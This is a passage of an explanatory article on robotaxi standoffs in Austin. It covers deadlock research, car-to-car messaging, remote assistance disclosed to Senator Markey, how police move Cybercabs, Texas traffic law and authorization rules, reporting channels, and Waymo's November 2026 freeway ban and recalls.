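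The rear Waymo left the Cybercab no room to reverse, so *q* = 0. The chance of clearing the jam is therefore *p*, and the front Waymo should always back up. In theory, this made the standoff easier to resolve than one between two cars with free road behind them, because the two facing cars were not in symmetrical positions. The front Waymo's roof sensors may well have detected the second Waymo behind the low Cybercab. If the road behind the front Waymo was clear, a simple rule such as "the car with room backs up" would have ended the standoff.

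In *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) survey research on robots that meet in places such as doorways and hallways. They too identify symmetry as the problem. Robots with the same information and incentives can deadlock or move back and forth unless something breaks the tie. One remedy is a right-hand rule, under which robots give way in a fixed clockwise order. This resolves conflicts but can be unfair and send robots on less efficient routes. Chandra and colleagues recommend preventing deadlocks over resolving them, because a robot that waits for a deadlock before acting has already lost time.

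Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, prove that robots can avoid deadlock without exchanging messages or following preset priorities. Each robot stays on its path and changes only its speed. Its controller keeps a running value that rises if the robot is likely to reach a crossing point first and falls if it is likely to arrive later. A positive value speeds the robot up and a negative one slows it down. Speeding up makes the robot even more likely to arrive first, which raises the value further, so a tiny difference grows into a clear order. An exact tie is unstable, and a little sensor noise can break it.

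The proof doesn't cover the Austin standoff, because it excludes head-on encounters. Each robot's contested stretch of road begins at a distance *d*/sin *α* before the point where the paths cross, where *d* is the safe separation and *α* is the angle between the paths. With a separation of 10 feet, that distance is 10 feet if the paths meet at a right angle and 58 feet if they meet at 10 degrees. When the paths meet head-on, sin *α* is zero and the distance is undefined. Two cars facing each other in one lane can't get past by changing speed, so at least one has to change its path. Sinhmar and colleagues also assume that every robot uses their controller, whereas Waymo and Tesla write their own software.

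### Standoffs in Austin and San Francisco

A video of another Austin standoff circulated about a week before Dowling's posts. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), published on 27 October, describes a Waymo I-PACE and a Zoox meeting head-on in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, makes box-shaped cars with no steering wheel or pedals. A Cybercab was also caught in the jam. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up to make room, without success.

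Herger (2026) had shared what is presumably the same video a day earlier in *First Robotaxi Triell*, crediting it to amused pedestrians. Herger doesn't name the city, and neither account says how the standoff ended. A trade site uploaded the 凤凰网 article to the portal, and the article's details come from whoever was filming, so it is not much stronger evidence than Dowling's posts.

If the description is right, the October standoff was closer to a livelock than a deadlock, because the cars moved but the jam remained. A Waymo that keeps edging forward is not a frozen robot either. The Cybercab reversed in that standoff, which suggests that Tesla's software can back a Cybercab up to let another car through. On 3 November, the second Waymo would have blocked that move.

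Rivalry between companies may not explain the two Austin standoffs, because Waymos also get stuck with one another. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* describes three of them stuck on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco, apparently all without passengers. Two had touched, and the third, heading the other way, had stopped. They stayed there until someone who looked like a Waymo technician got into one and moved it.

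The contact makes this an imperfect example. InsideEVs explains that a Waymo makes a controlled stop when it detects abnormal force. The first two cars may therefore have stopped because they had touched, with only the third waiting for the road to clear.

California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes a November 2024 standoff that involved only Waymos. Two were stuck behind an Amazon van. A third had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, and a fourth was stuck behind the third. As in Austin, a car that might have reversed had another right behind it. The case shows that a shared operator is not enough to prevent a standoff. An expert quoted in the article gives a plausible reason: "Each vehicle acts independently to stay safe." Shared software could even make standoffs more likely, since identical cars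 in mirror-image positions will tend to make the same decision.

### Would messages between the cars help?

According to 凤凰网, the October standoff happened because rival companies' cars could not communicate and agree on who goes first. Human drivers do this with eye contact and gestures. An obvious proposal is for robotaxis to exchange messages.

Standards for communication between cars already exist. SAE International's J2735 defines a basic safety message, in which a car broadcasts its position, speed and heading, typically ten times a second. NHTSA proposed in 2017 to make such messages compulsory for new cars, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. The messages would have added little in Austin, because the cars were in plain view of one another. Each car lacked information about the others' plans. A second SAE standard, J3216, covers this by distinguishing cars that share their status,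 cars that share their intentions, cars that seek an agreement and cars that follow instructions.

Li and colleagues offer some of the best recent evidence in favour. They note that two cautious cars at an intersection without signals "can wait for each other indefinitely", so they give their simulated cars a shared order of priority. The car that expects to arrive first where the paths meet has priority, and the cars' numbers settle ties. The other car treats a box of road there, about 23 by 13 feet, as an obstacle until the first has passed. If the car with priority can't move within four seconds, the order can change.

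In 46 simulated scenarios with 175 connected cars, 21 cars collided with another vehicle when the cars exchanged no messages, compared with 8 when they exchanged messages. That is 7.4 fewer per 100 cars (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. The result concerns collisions, not standoffs. The messages carried the cars' detections and plans as well as the priority order, so it is unclear how much the order contributed. Li and colleagues also assume that every message arrives on time.

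Research on smaller robots is closer to the Austin problem. In *GameChat* (2025), two robots deadlock when they can't communicate but get past each other when they can discuss, in ordinary language, whose task is more urgent. Chandra and colleagues describe ORCA-MAPF, a method in which robots start sharing their positions when their average speed drops too low. Each robot then computes the same joint plan from the same data, so they agree without a central controller. In some tests, this raised the success rate from 15% to 99%.

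For the standoff on 3 November, the benefit of messages between the cars depends on which way out was open. The front Waymo needed no agreement to back up, though a message that the Cybercab couldn't reverse might have prompted it to do so sooner. The rear Waymo could in principle have sent this message through Waymo's own network, without Tesla's involvement. Messages between the two companies' cars would have mattered more if the front Waymo couldn't reverse, because the Cybercab could then have sent the rear Waymo a request to back up first. They would also have helped if the front Waymo's software had the lane's direction wrong, because they would have shown that the front Waymo and the Cybercab both claimed priority.

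A priority order alone would not have been enough. Li and colleagues' rule keeps a car out of a space that another car needs, but the front Waymo was already in it. The companies would also have to agree on which car backs up, how far, and what happens if a third car is behind.

Cost is probably the weakest objection. Robotaxis already have mobile data connections, and a delay of a second or two is acceptable when the cars are stopped, so the companies' servers could relay the messages without new radios in the cars. Most of the expense would come from agreeing on a format and testing it against a competitor's software.

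Getting the cars to trust each other's messages is harder. A Waymo that reversed at a Tesla's request could still hit a cyclist, so it would have to check the road with its own sensors and be able to refuse. Chandra and colleagues also point out that a robot's priorities are usually private. A company would therefore have an incentive to program its cars to always signal that they were in a hurry, so that they got through first. A rule based on things both cars can observe, such as which one is on the wrong side of the yellow line, would be harder to exploit.

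The most serious objection is that few other cars on the road would be sending messages. If 1% of cars could negotiate and cars met at random, both cars would have the equipment in only one meeting in 10,000. Robotaxis are concentrated in the same parts of Austin, so they meet one another more often than that, but most of the cars they face still have human drivers. If Dowling had been driving an ordinary car that afternoon, the front Waymo would have received no message and would still have had to back up.

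## Getting stuck robotaxis moving again

Nobody has reported what prompted a car to back up and end the standoff on 3 November. It could have been the car's own software, remote staff, company employees who drove to the scene, or the police. Companies try these options in roughly that order.

Much of what the public knows about remote staff comes from one round of letters. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven self-driving companies. Waymo and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied on 17 February, and Tesla replied on 26 March. The companies chose what to reveal, and Markey's office criticised them for it in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

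### The car's own attempts

A stopped robotaxi keeps looking for a path without anyone's help. This usually works, at least for Waymo, which told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests for help before a person answers. A path opens when, for example, a van pulls away or a pedestrian finishes crossing. This fails when nothing around the car changes, which is likely in a standoff because the obstacles are other waiting cars. Neither company told Markey how long a car waits before it requests help.

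### Remote assistance

Waymo's agents advise a car only when its software sends a request, and they don't watch the cars between requests. Each request goes to a pool of agents, and the one who answers it then returns to the pool. The tasks range from checking whether anyone is in the car to suggesting a path round an obstacle. The car's software can reject or delay a suggestion. Waymo's letter describes a car that held off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space and then rejoined the road on the agent's suggestion. The front Waymo in Austin needed to make a similar manoeuvre.

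A car may not request help when its software is wrong but registers no uncertainty. The front Waymo, for example, might not have sent a request if its software had the lane's direction wrong and was waiting for the Cybercab to move. Waymo says its cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, which makes such a failure less likely.

Tesla's remote staff respond to riders as well as cars, so Dowling could have started a session himself. Tesla's staff can also do more than Waymo's agents, according to the two companies' letters.

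| | Waymo, February 2026 | Tesla, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a session | The car | The car or the rider |
| Staff on duty | About 70 worldwide | Not disclosed |
| Where they work | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto, California |
| What they normally do | Answer questions, suggest paths | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, reboot it |
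| Whether they can drive the car | No, but a tool can prompt a stopped car off a fast road | Yes, as a last resort |
| Speed limit | 2 mph with that tool | Takeover at 2 mph or less, then up to 10 mph |
| Average time to answer | "a matter of seconds" | Not disclosed |

Remote assistance worked in a case in Houston on 17 March 2026. At about 4:45 p.m., commuter Craig Funni filmed a Waymo stopped at the entrance to a reversible carpool lane on St. Joseph Parkway while other drivers squeezed past. Waymo told the local station ABC13 that the car had tried to turn west into the lane while traffic there was running east. According to Hoodline, Waymo's remote staff then guided the car to back up and clear the intersection. Waymo said it was investigating and would change its operations to prevent similar turns. It had opened its driverless service in Houston only weeks earlier.

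This is the closest known parallel to what the front Waymo needed to do. The Houston car had tried to enter a lane running the other way at an intersection in rush-hour traffic, and it got out by reversing on advice. Hoodline describes the jam as brief but gives no duration. The Houston car didn't have another robotaxi blocking its front, but that should make little difference when reversing.

Help can also take far longer. In a TikTok video posted on 20 May 2026, a user named Emily said she had spent 50 minutes stuck between two Waymos at a traffic light. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* (Wilson, 2026) recounts that she called 911 after the light had gone through about ten cycles. The dispatcher already knew about the cars and was sending an officer. One Waymo then began to reverse. Emily feared it would hit another driver, but it opened a gap, and a woman from the car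 behind got out and guided her through.

The 50-minute figure may be exaggerated. Ten light cycles in 50 minutes would average five minutes each, and most traffic lights take two minutes or less, so Emily either waited less or undercounted the cycles. Ten two-minute cycles would still be a 20-minute wait. Wilson doesn't name the city or say when the Waymos left, and the article includes no comment from Waymo. The cars may not have sent a request, or an agent may have answered within seconds without getting them moving. Waymo's average measures only the time to an answer, not how long a road stays blocked.

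Too few agents could also cause a long wait. Waymo declined to give Markey its ratio of agents to cars, but it can be estimated from the company's other answers. With about 70 agents on duty and more than 3,000 cars, Waymo has roughly one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so each agent on duty covers about 340 miles of driving an hour. That may be manageable when requests are short and scattered, but too much when many cars stop at once, as they did in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Outsiders can't calculate the workload because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in.

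Remote agents can also answer quickly but incorrectly, as in the school-bus case of 12 January. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the agent wrongly told the Waymo it could pass, though the agent only answered a question about the bus. The difference matters because every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the case as a reason to doubt that assurance.

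The doubt is justified, at least for questions of fact. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and reject it if a cyclist is in the way. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer to a question its own software couldn't settle. In a standoff, an agent who wrongly confirmed a lane's direction could leave the car waiting for oncoming traffic to back off.

Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence or saw the scene too late because of a slow connection. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems a likely cause, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's median one-way delay for its American centres is about 150 milliseconds.

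### Remote driving

In remote driving, a person elsewhere directly controls the car's steering and speed. Tesla allows it only after staff have tried everything else. In its letter, Tesla gives the speed limit for taking over as 2 mph in one answer, but says in another that the car must be stationary. Either way, staff can't take over a car that is moving with traffic. Tesla's system also checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands. Tesla says the purpose is to move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for emergency crews or its own field staff.

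Waymo says it has never used remote driving, and it doesn't count its 2 mph tool as such, though the tool comes close. When a car has stopped on a fast road next to the shoulder, a specially trained agent in the US can prompt it to creep forward a short distance at fixed steering angles until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

The industry's own guidelines limit remote assistance to advice. Aurora led the work on their definitions. According to Waymo, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote programme in 2025 and confirmed that it follows the guidelines. Tesla's last resort clearly falls outside the guidelines.

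Connection delays matter much more for remote driving than for remote advice. An agent advising a stationary car spends seconds looking at the scene, so an extra tenth of a second is trivial. Markey's office objects to a difference of that size between Waymo's agents in the Philippines, whose median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, and those in the US, whose median is 150. It also cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at Tesla's 10 mph limit travels about 4.4 feet in that time, which may be more than the gap between two cars standing nose to nose. At 2 mph it travels less than a foot. Tesla gave Markey no figures for its delays.

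Remote driving would have done little to free the cars in Austin, because the Cybercab was boxed in and Waymo's remote-driving tool only moves a car forward. The best remote option was for a Waymo agent to suggest that the front Waymo reverse or the rear one make room.

### Company staff on the road

If remote help fails, the company can send someone. A Waymo technician can get in and drive the car, as an apparent technician did in the San Francisco jam of three Waymos. Waymo's Event Response Team, a senior group of remote agents in the US, deals with police and passengers after serious incidents and arranges towing. Tesla has a field response team for its robotaxis, and its *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), which covers the Model Y robotaxi, says the company may send staff to a severe incident. None of these documents guarantees an arrival time, and anyone sent has to get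 through the traffic that the stuck cars are holding up.

Towing is the slowest option, and it is harder with a Cybercab. According to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), all four wheels must be off the ground during transport, because spinning wheels can cause the motor to generate power and overheat. Tesla recommends a flatbed. The towing strap is behind the front licence plate, which on 3 November faced the nose of a Waymo. A tow crew would probably have had to move one of the Waymos before winching the Cybercab out.

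### When an officer takes the wheel

The police can arrive sooner than company staff, and a steering wheel lets them move the car immediately. On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others at Buford's, in the nightlife district on West Sixth Street in Austin. A Waymo on its way to pick up a rider blocked an ambulance, and the ambulance driver had to find another route.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* describes a bystander's video of what followed. The Waymo inches forward as a police car pulls up behind it, and an officer gets out and speaks to the company through the car's speaker system. The officer then got in and drove the Waymo into a nearby parking garage. According to the Texas Tribune, the officer took over the car less than a minute and a half after arriving.

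Waymo told reporters that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and that a nearby officer had assisted. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* includes this statement but describes the car as edging forward without clearing the road. Both accounts could be true, since a car halfway through a U-turn in a crowded street would be sideways across it and might only be able to creep.

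Robert Luckritz, chief of Austin-Travis County's emergency medical service, told CBS News that crews were on the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the blockage had affected any patient. The 57-second figure doesn't measure how long the blocked ambulance was delayed. The Tribune's timing starts when the officer reached the car, so the Waymo was in the way for longer than the Tribune's figure.

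The officer was quick partly because Austin had trained its emergency crews to handle stopped driverless cars, while officials in Dallas were still working out their procedures that month. Police were also already heading to the shooting. A standoff with no injuries on a Tuesday afternoon is a much lower priority, so waiting for an officer could easily take longer than the officer's work at the scene.

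### Moving a car without a steering wheel

Tesla gives officers three steps for moving its Model Y robotaxis. They first ask Tesla to move the car remotely. If Tesla can't, they request access to the controls and show a badge to a camera on the pillar behind the front door. Once Tesla verifies them, they can drive the car away. If that fails, they call for a tow.

The second step is harder in a Cybercab, which Tesla's guide describes as "not typically equipped with a steering wheel", although some test cars have a wheel and pedals. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) describes a grey box on the touchscreen that an officer would apparently swipe up and down to drive forwards and backwards, and sideways to steer, with buttons for stopping and sounding the horn. Two riders found the box on their screens in early September, but neither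 could move the car with it.

Officers contact Tesla to unlock the joystick, as they would for a Model Y. Tesla's Cybercab plan, as quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*, allows them to move the car with its on-board controls if it is in the roadway or in a dangerous position. Tesla's one-page rescue sheet allows them only to move the car briefly to a safer place.

Tesla gave Austin's emergency crews time with the Cybercab before it entered public service, according to *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* (Chemello, 2026). *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026) reported on 30 September that crews had recently completed training.

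The city's fire chief, Matthew McElearney, was not reassured. He told NBC News that the touchscreen needs power, limits the car's speed and takes "training or maybe some finesse" (reported in Wilkins, 2026, *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab*). He worried that someone would try to roll the car slowly and "it zigs when it's supposed to zag". Gloves, sweat, dust or crash damage could also make the screen unusable. McElearney wants federal regulators to require steering wheels and has raised concerns about Waymo's and Zoox's cars too.

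His criticism is strongest for crashes and fires. In a standoff, the Cybercab has power and an undamaged screen, and the officer needs to move it only a few feet. But it may have to move between two other cars, and a clumsy swipe on the screen could cause a collision.

If the screen fails, the June version of Tesla's guide allows people to push the car a very short distance, as long as there is little risk of fire or electric shock and the car still has low-voltage power. Officers must ask Tesla for help, and the car must be in Neutral, or the motor can overheat. The parking brake comes on if the car rolls faster than 5 mph. Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs* highlights an instruction to turn the front tyres by hand if necessary. It also quotes wording about on-board controls that doesn't appear in the June instructions for moving the car, so Tesla seems to have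 revised them before or soon after the launch.

### What to do at a standoff

A passenger should first contact the company. Tesla's staff can talk to riders through the car and, if necessary, move it. It also makes sense to keep the seat belt on and the doors shut while the car or remote staff look for a way out, because Tesla designed the Cybercab to stop driving itself and park if a passenger unbuckles or a door stays open. Dowling presumably got out to take his street-level photo, so his Cybercab may have been unable to move for part of the standoff even if the road had cleared.

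Anyone who feels unsafe should get out when traffic allows. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* tells passengers to open the door from the touchscreen when possible. Lifting the door lever gently also opens it, and pulling the lever all the way up opens it in an emergency or when the car has no power.

The City of Austin advises calling 911 if a self-driving car is creating a dangerous situation. For less urgent problems, a driver stuck behind the cars can call 311, the city's non-emergency line, and choose "Non-Emergency Vehicle Issues", or contact the company. Leaving a gap ahead is also sensible, because the easiest way to end a standoff usually starts with a car reversing.

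The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) page links to plans from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and others, which contain the companies' instructions for officers. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) gives the website for checking whether a car has state authorization, though this check can wait until the road is clear.

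With a Tesla, the officer should call the company's 24-hour line for emergency crews and wait for confirmation that the car has stopped driving itself before handling it. According to the Model Y plan, Tesla designed those cars to respond to clear hand signals from emergency crews, so directing one by hand may be enough. It may also help to avoid following the car with lights and sirens, because a Model Y then pulls over and switches off its self-driving mode, which only Tesla can switch back on. The officer can also ask Tesla to keep its robotaxis at least 1,000 feet away for about an hour, so that no more add to the blockage.

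With cars lined up as they were on 3 November, an officer should start with the front Waymo. It has a steering wheel, and if the road behind it is clear, no other car has to move first.

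## Reporting the event and holding the operator to account

An officer who came to clear the road on 3 November could also have written a ticket. Two provisions of the Texas *Transportation Code* fit Dowling's account. Section 545.101 requires a driver turning right at an intersection to approach and turn as close as practicable to the right-hand kerb or road edge. Section 545.051 requires a driver to keep to the right half of any road that is wide enough, with a few exceptions. Breaking either rule is a minor offence, usually with a fine of no more than $200. That would be trivial for Waymo, but the ticket would put the turn on an official record.

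### Proving a violation

A case under the turning rule would rest on Dowling's testimony or on a recording, because his photos don't show how the car moved. The wording also leaves room for a defence, since a wide turn may have been as close to the kerb as was practicable if a truck stood at the corner. *Transportation Code charts*, from the Texas prosecutors' association (TDCAA), lists the offence as "Turn Into Proper Lane at Intersection", but the provision on right turns mentions only the kerb or road edge.

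A violation of the keep-right rule is easier to prove because it concerns where the car was. A prosecutor would have to show that the street carried traffic in both directions, that it was wide enough, that the Waymo was left of the centre and that no exception applied. A photo showing the yellow line and street imagery could be enough to prove the first three.

Proving a violation of section 545.051 would not require showing that the Waymo endangered anyone. In the prosecutors' forum thread *Drive Right Side of Roadway/Maintain Single Lane*, a member points out that the section has no wording about whether the movement was safe, unlike the rule on staying within a lane. The member cites two Texas appeal decisions, from 2009 and 2012, though the forum post itself has no legal weight.

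The exceptions matter most if something was blocking the correct lane. The code defines passing as overtaking a vehicle that is moving in the same direction, so a parked truck counts as an obstruction instead. A driver may cross the centre to get round an obstruction only if it is necessary, and must give way to any oncoming vehicle that is an immediate hazard. A Waymo that ended up nose to nose with an oncoming car had not really given way, so it might have been ticketed even if it had a lawful reason for crossing the centre. Its best defence would be that the Cybercab was still far away when the Waymo pulled out.

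Other street layouts would change which rule applied. On a one-way street, drivers needn't keep right but must go in the signed direction, so at least one of two cars facing each other would be going the wrong way. On a street too narrow for two full lanes, perhaps like the one where a Waymo met a Zoox in October, each driver must give the other half the road or as much of it as possible. If the Cybercab was the car on the wrong side, it may also have broken the rule that generally bars drivers from being on the left when approaching within 100 feet of a city intersection.

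### Who answers for the car

A ticket for a bad turn normally goes to the driver, but the front Waymo apparently had no human driver. In 2017, Texas made the owner of the driving system the car's operator for the purposes of traffic law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) replaced that rule, so an automated driving system is now itself the operator while it is switched on. Since software can't be fined, the citation goes to the company that holds the state authorization for the car, which is Waymo for the front Waymo and Tesla for the Cybercab. Dowling, as a passenger, would not have received a citation.

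The bill also removed the words "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator" from the definition of an automated driving system. A Waymo's system therefore still fits the definition, and is still driving, when a remote agent advises it, so Waymo would receive the ticket even if the agent's answer had caused the turn.

The law is less clear about remote driving. It defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle, and its rule on citations applies only while the driving system is engaged. A Tesla employee steering a Cybercab from Palo Alto is not in the vehicle, and the system may not count as engaged. Tesla would presumably still be held responsible for its employee, but the law doesn't specify how.

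Under the statute, the citation goes to the company. TxDMV's handout for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), defines the operator as "the entity or person who causes the Automated Driving System to engage", which an officer could take to mean a passenger who starts the ride from a touchscreen. The statute takes precedence over the handout.

### Getting an authorization

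Senate Bill 2807 took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies didn't need an authorization until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the final rules came into force. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the rules to robotaxis that had blocked emergency crews. The legislature passed the bill the year before a Waymo blocked an ambulance on West Sixth Street in March 2026, so that incident can't have prompted it.

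An applicant must state that each of its cars:

- can obey Texas traffic law
- has a recording device
- has a driving system that complies with federal law
- can reach a minimal risk condition if that system fails
- has a Texas registration and title
- has the required insurance

The company must also give the state police a plan for emergency crews that covers how to reach the company's support staff, how to move and tow the car, and how to tell whether the car is driving itself.

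These are declarations, and the law doesn't require the state to test them. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles must approve any complete application. The authorization is free and never expires, but the company has to report important changes within 30 days. Carrying passengers commercially in a driverless car without authorization is a Class B misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

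A single wrong-lane turn wouldn't make Waymo's declaration false. The company has to declare that its cars are capable of obeying traffic law, and a car that turns correctly thousands of times clearly is.

### When the state can restrict a company

The department can suspend, revoke or cancel an authorization, or restrict how the cars operate under it. It can act immediately when a company fails to supply an updated document, but it has to act more slowly in cases of dangerous driving.

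The department must first determine that a car is "not in safe operational condition" and that its operation endangers the public. That phrase fits a car with worn brakes better than one whose software picks the wrong lane. The law also defines endangering the public narrowly, as operation that has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. Serious bodily injury means death or a substantial risk of it, serious permanent disfigurement, or the lasting loss or impairment of a bodily function, so bruises from a low-speed bump wouldn't qualify.

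The department then sends the company a notice with its evidence and gives it a reasonable period to correct the problem. If the company corrects the problem and certifies how, it avoids the penalty. Otherwise the department issues a decision. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, the department has 10 more to finish it, and the penalty takes effect only after that. A company that ignored the notice could therefore keep its cars running for up to 20 days after the decision.

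After that, the company can request a hearing before a separate state office. If the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorization back. TxDMV counts the 60 days from its request for the hearing, but the statute counts them from TxDMV's final determination, which leaves less time for the hearing.

### Where the standoff would be on record

Dowling's posts reached X and EVwire, but the Austin incident log, the city's public dashboard of reported problems with self-driving cars, omits anything reported only on social media. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page, staff compile the log from 311 requests and other city departments, and update it on Mondays. If Dowling or a driver stuck behind the cars had contacted 311 that Tuesday, an entry could have appeared on 9 November. The city doesn't validate these reports, so an entry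 would not have confirmed that the standoff happened.

People report blockages even when nobody is hurt. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* describes a complaint, made through the city's reporting system, alleging that a Waymo stopped cars from entering or leaving a church parking garage for more than five minutes during Sunday services.

Neither Waymo nor Tesla seems to have had a duty to report the standoff. Senate Bill 2807 requires companies to follow the state's ordinary crash rules after a collision, but it has no such requirement for a blocked road or a wrong-lane turn. Federal rules also cover collisions, which companies must report to NHTSA within one day, five days or about 45 days, depending on severity. The event could have entered the federal data if the front Waymo had hit the Cybercab, but a near miss didn't have to be reported.

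Even a federal crash report might not have explained much. According to Fortune (2026), Tesla can notify NHTSA of a crash but withhold the description as confidential business information.

| Type of report | Who makes it | What it puts on record | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 call | Anyone who sees danger | A call to the emergency services, and possibly a log entry | Meant for dangerous situations |
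| 311 request | Anyone | An entry in the Austin incident log | The city doesn't validate it |
| Traffic citation | A police officer | An alleged violation by the company's car | The officer needs evidence |
| State complaint | The public or police | A safety concern about an authorized company | Action requires a risk of serious injury |
| Report to the company | A passenger or anyone else | An entry in the company's own files | The public may never see it |
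| Federal crash report | The company | Data about a collision | No collision, no report |

A 311 request would have been Dowling's simplest way to get the standoff into a public record. City staff pass reports of safety risks to the companies, so Waymo might have heard about the turn that way too. The city's contact list includes a complaint form for Waymo but only a press address for Tesla, though Tesla's passengers can reach the company from the car.

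### Whether the standoff meets the state's test

The state opened its own complaint form to the public when enforcement began. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) describes the form as a way to report "serious public safety concerns" and says state and local police handle ordinary traffic enforcement.

The department has described its threshold inconsistently. The statute requires that serious injury has happened or is *likely*, but the department says in the police handout that it may act only if a car is operating in a way that *could* cause serious injury. On its website, it invites complaints on the same basis and says it is "unlikely" to act on anything less. Many more driving errors could cause serious injury than are likely to.

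Three motionless cars meet neither version, unless they are delaying an ambulance. A complaint about the turn would fit the form, because a car that enters an oncoming lane could cause a head-on crash. The turn probably wouldn't justify action against Waymo, though, because a car turning at a city traffic light is usually moving slowly, and nobody has reported any contact.

Twenty such turns with a common cause would make a much stronger case. The department is more likely to find a pattern like this if people report individual turns, so it is worth filing a complaint even when one event is not enough on its own.

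### Tickets in Austin

Most public information about ticketing in Austin concerns parking. Waymo's cars have received 83 parking citations in the city since 2024, totaling $9,325, according to figures that The Wall Street Journal obtained through a records request and Carscoops relayed. Sixty-four were for tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking. These add up to 86, so some tickets presumably list more than one violation. The largest fine, $519, was for parking in a space for disabled drivers in September 2024. As of 15 July 2026, Waymo had paid all but $1,892.

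The figures leave out moving violations, so they don't show whether Austin police have ever ticketed a Waymo for a bad turn. Parking rules are easier to enforce against an empty car because the city tickets the vehicle rather than the driver, and the offence is usually still in progress when an officer arrives. A wrong-lane turn lasts a few seconds. The standoff was unusual because the Waymo stayed roughly where the turn had left it, so an officer arriving minutes later could still have seen which side of the yellow line it was on.

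An average ticket of about $112 is unlikely to change how a company of Waymo's size designs its software. Many of the tickets were for the same mistake, which also suggests that fines alone didn't fix it quickly. But the published totals don't show when most of the tickets were issued, so Waymo may have improved.

A human driver who keeps committing moving violations can eventually lose their licence. Senate Bill 2807 has no equivalent for a robotaxi company. It doesn't require police to send citations to the Department of Motor Vehicles, and no number of citations triggers a review.

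### California's freeway ban

California connects the two kinds of enforcement more closely. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law, has let police there give a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The company must pass the notice on to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permits and can restrict its fleet. This would apply even to a wrong-lane turn that hurt nobody.

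That agency used its powers in mid-November 2026 to bar Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Rivers describes what led to the ban. Three Waymos drove into an active construction zone, and a day later another tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, briefly driving onto the shoulder before police blocked it. A spokesperson for the department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated incursions into construction zones.

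Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, Weaver (2026) reported on 18 November in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*. Hogan describes the wider suspension as voluntary in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A decision by California's regulator thus led to a change that also applied in Texas.

The construction-zone incidents might also have met the Texas test, since cars that keep driving among road workers are likely to seriously injure one eventually. But Texas would first have had to give Waymo time to correct the problem, whereas California imposed its ban within about a week of the incidents on 9 November.

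### The November recalls

On 19 November, Waymo filed two software recalls with NHTSA. Rivers reports that each appears to cover the company's entire driverless fleet of 4,488 cars.

One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, the same problem as recall 26E035 in June. Waymo listed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Waymo has no final fix yet, so the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

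The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

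Neither recall covers a wrong-lane turn at a traffic light. But Waymo had to describe its 11 closed-lane incidents in the freeway recall, which shows that an event without a crash can enter the federal record. The Austin turn could enter the record in the same way if Waymo or NHTSA concluded that a safety defect caused it.

Events on Texas roads have led to recalls before. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a Waymo drove into flood water in April and that the company then recalled about 3,500 cars. NHTSA has stronger powers than a city. CBS News notes that the agency can act to take vehicles off the road if it finds a safety defect.

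### Checking whether a recall worked

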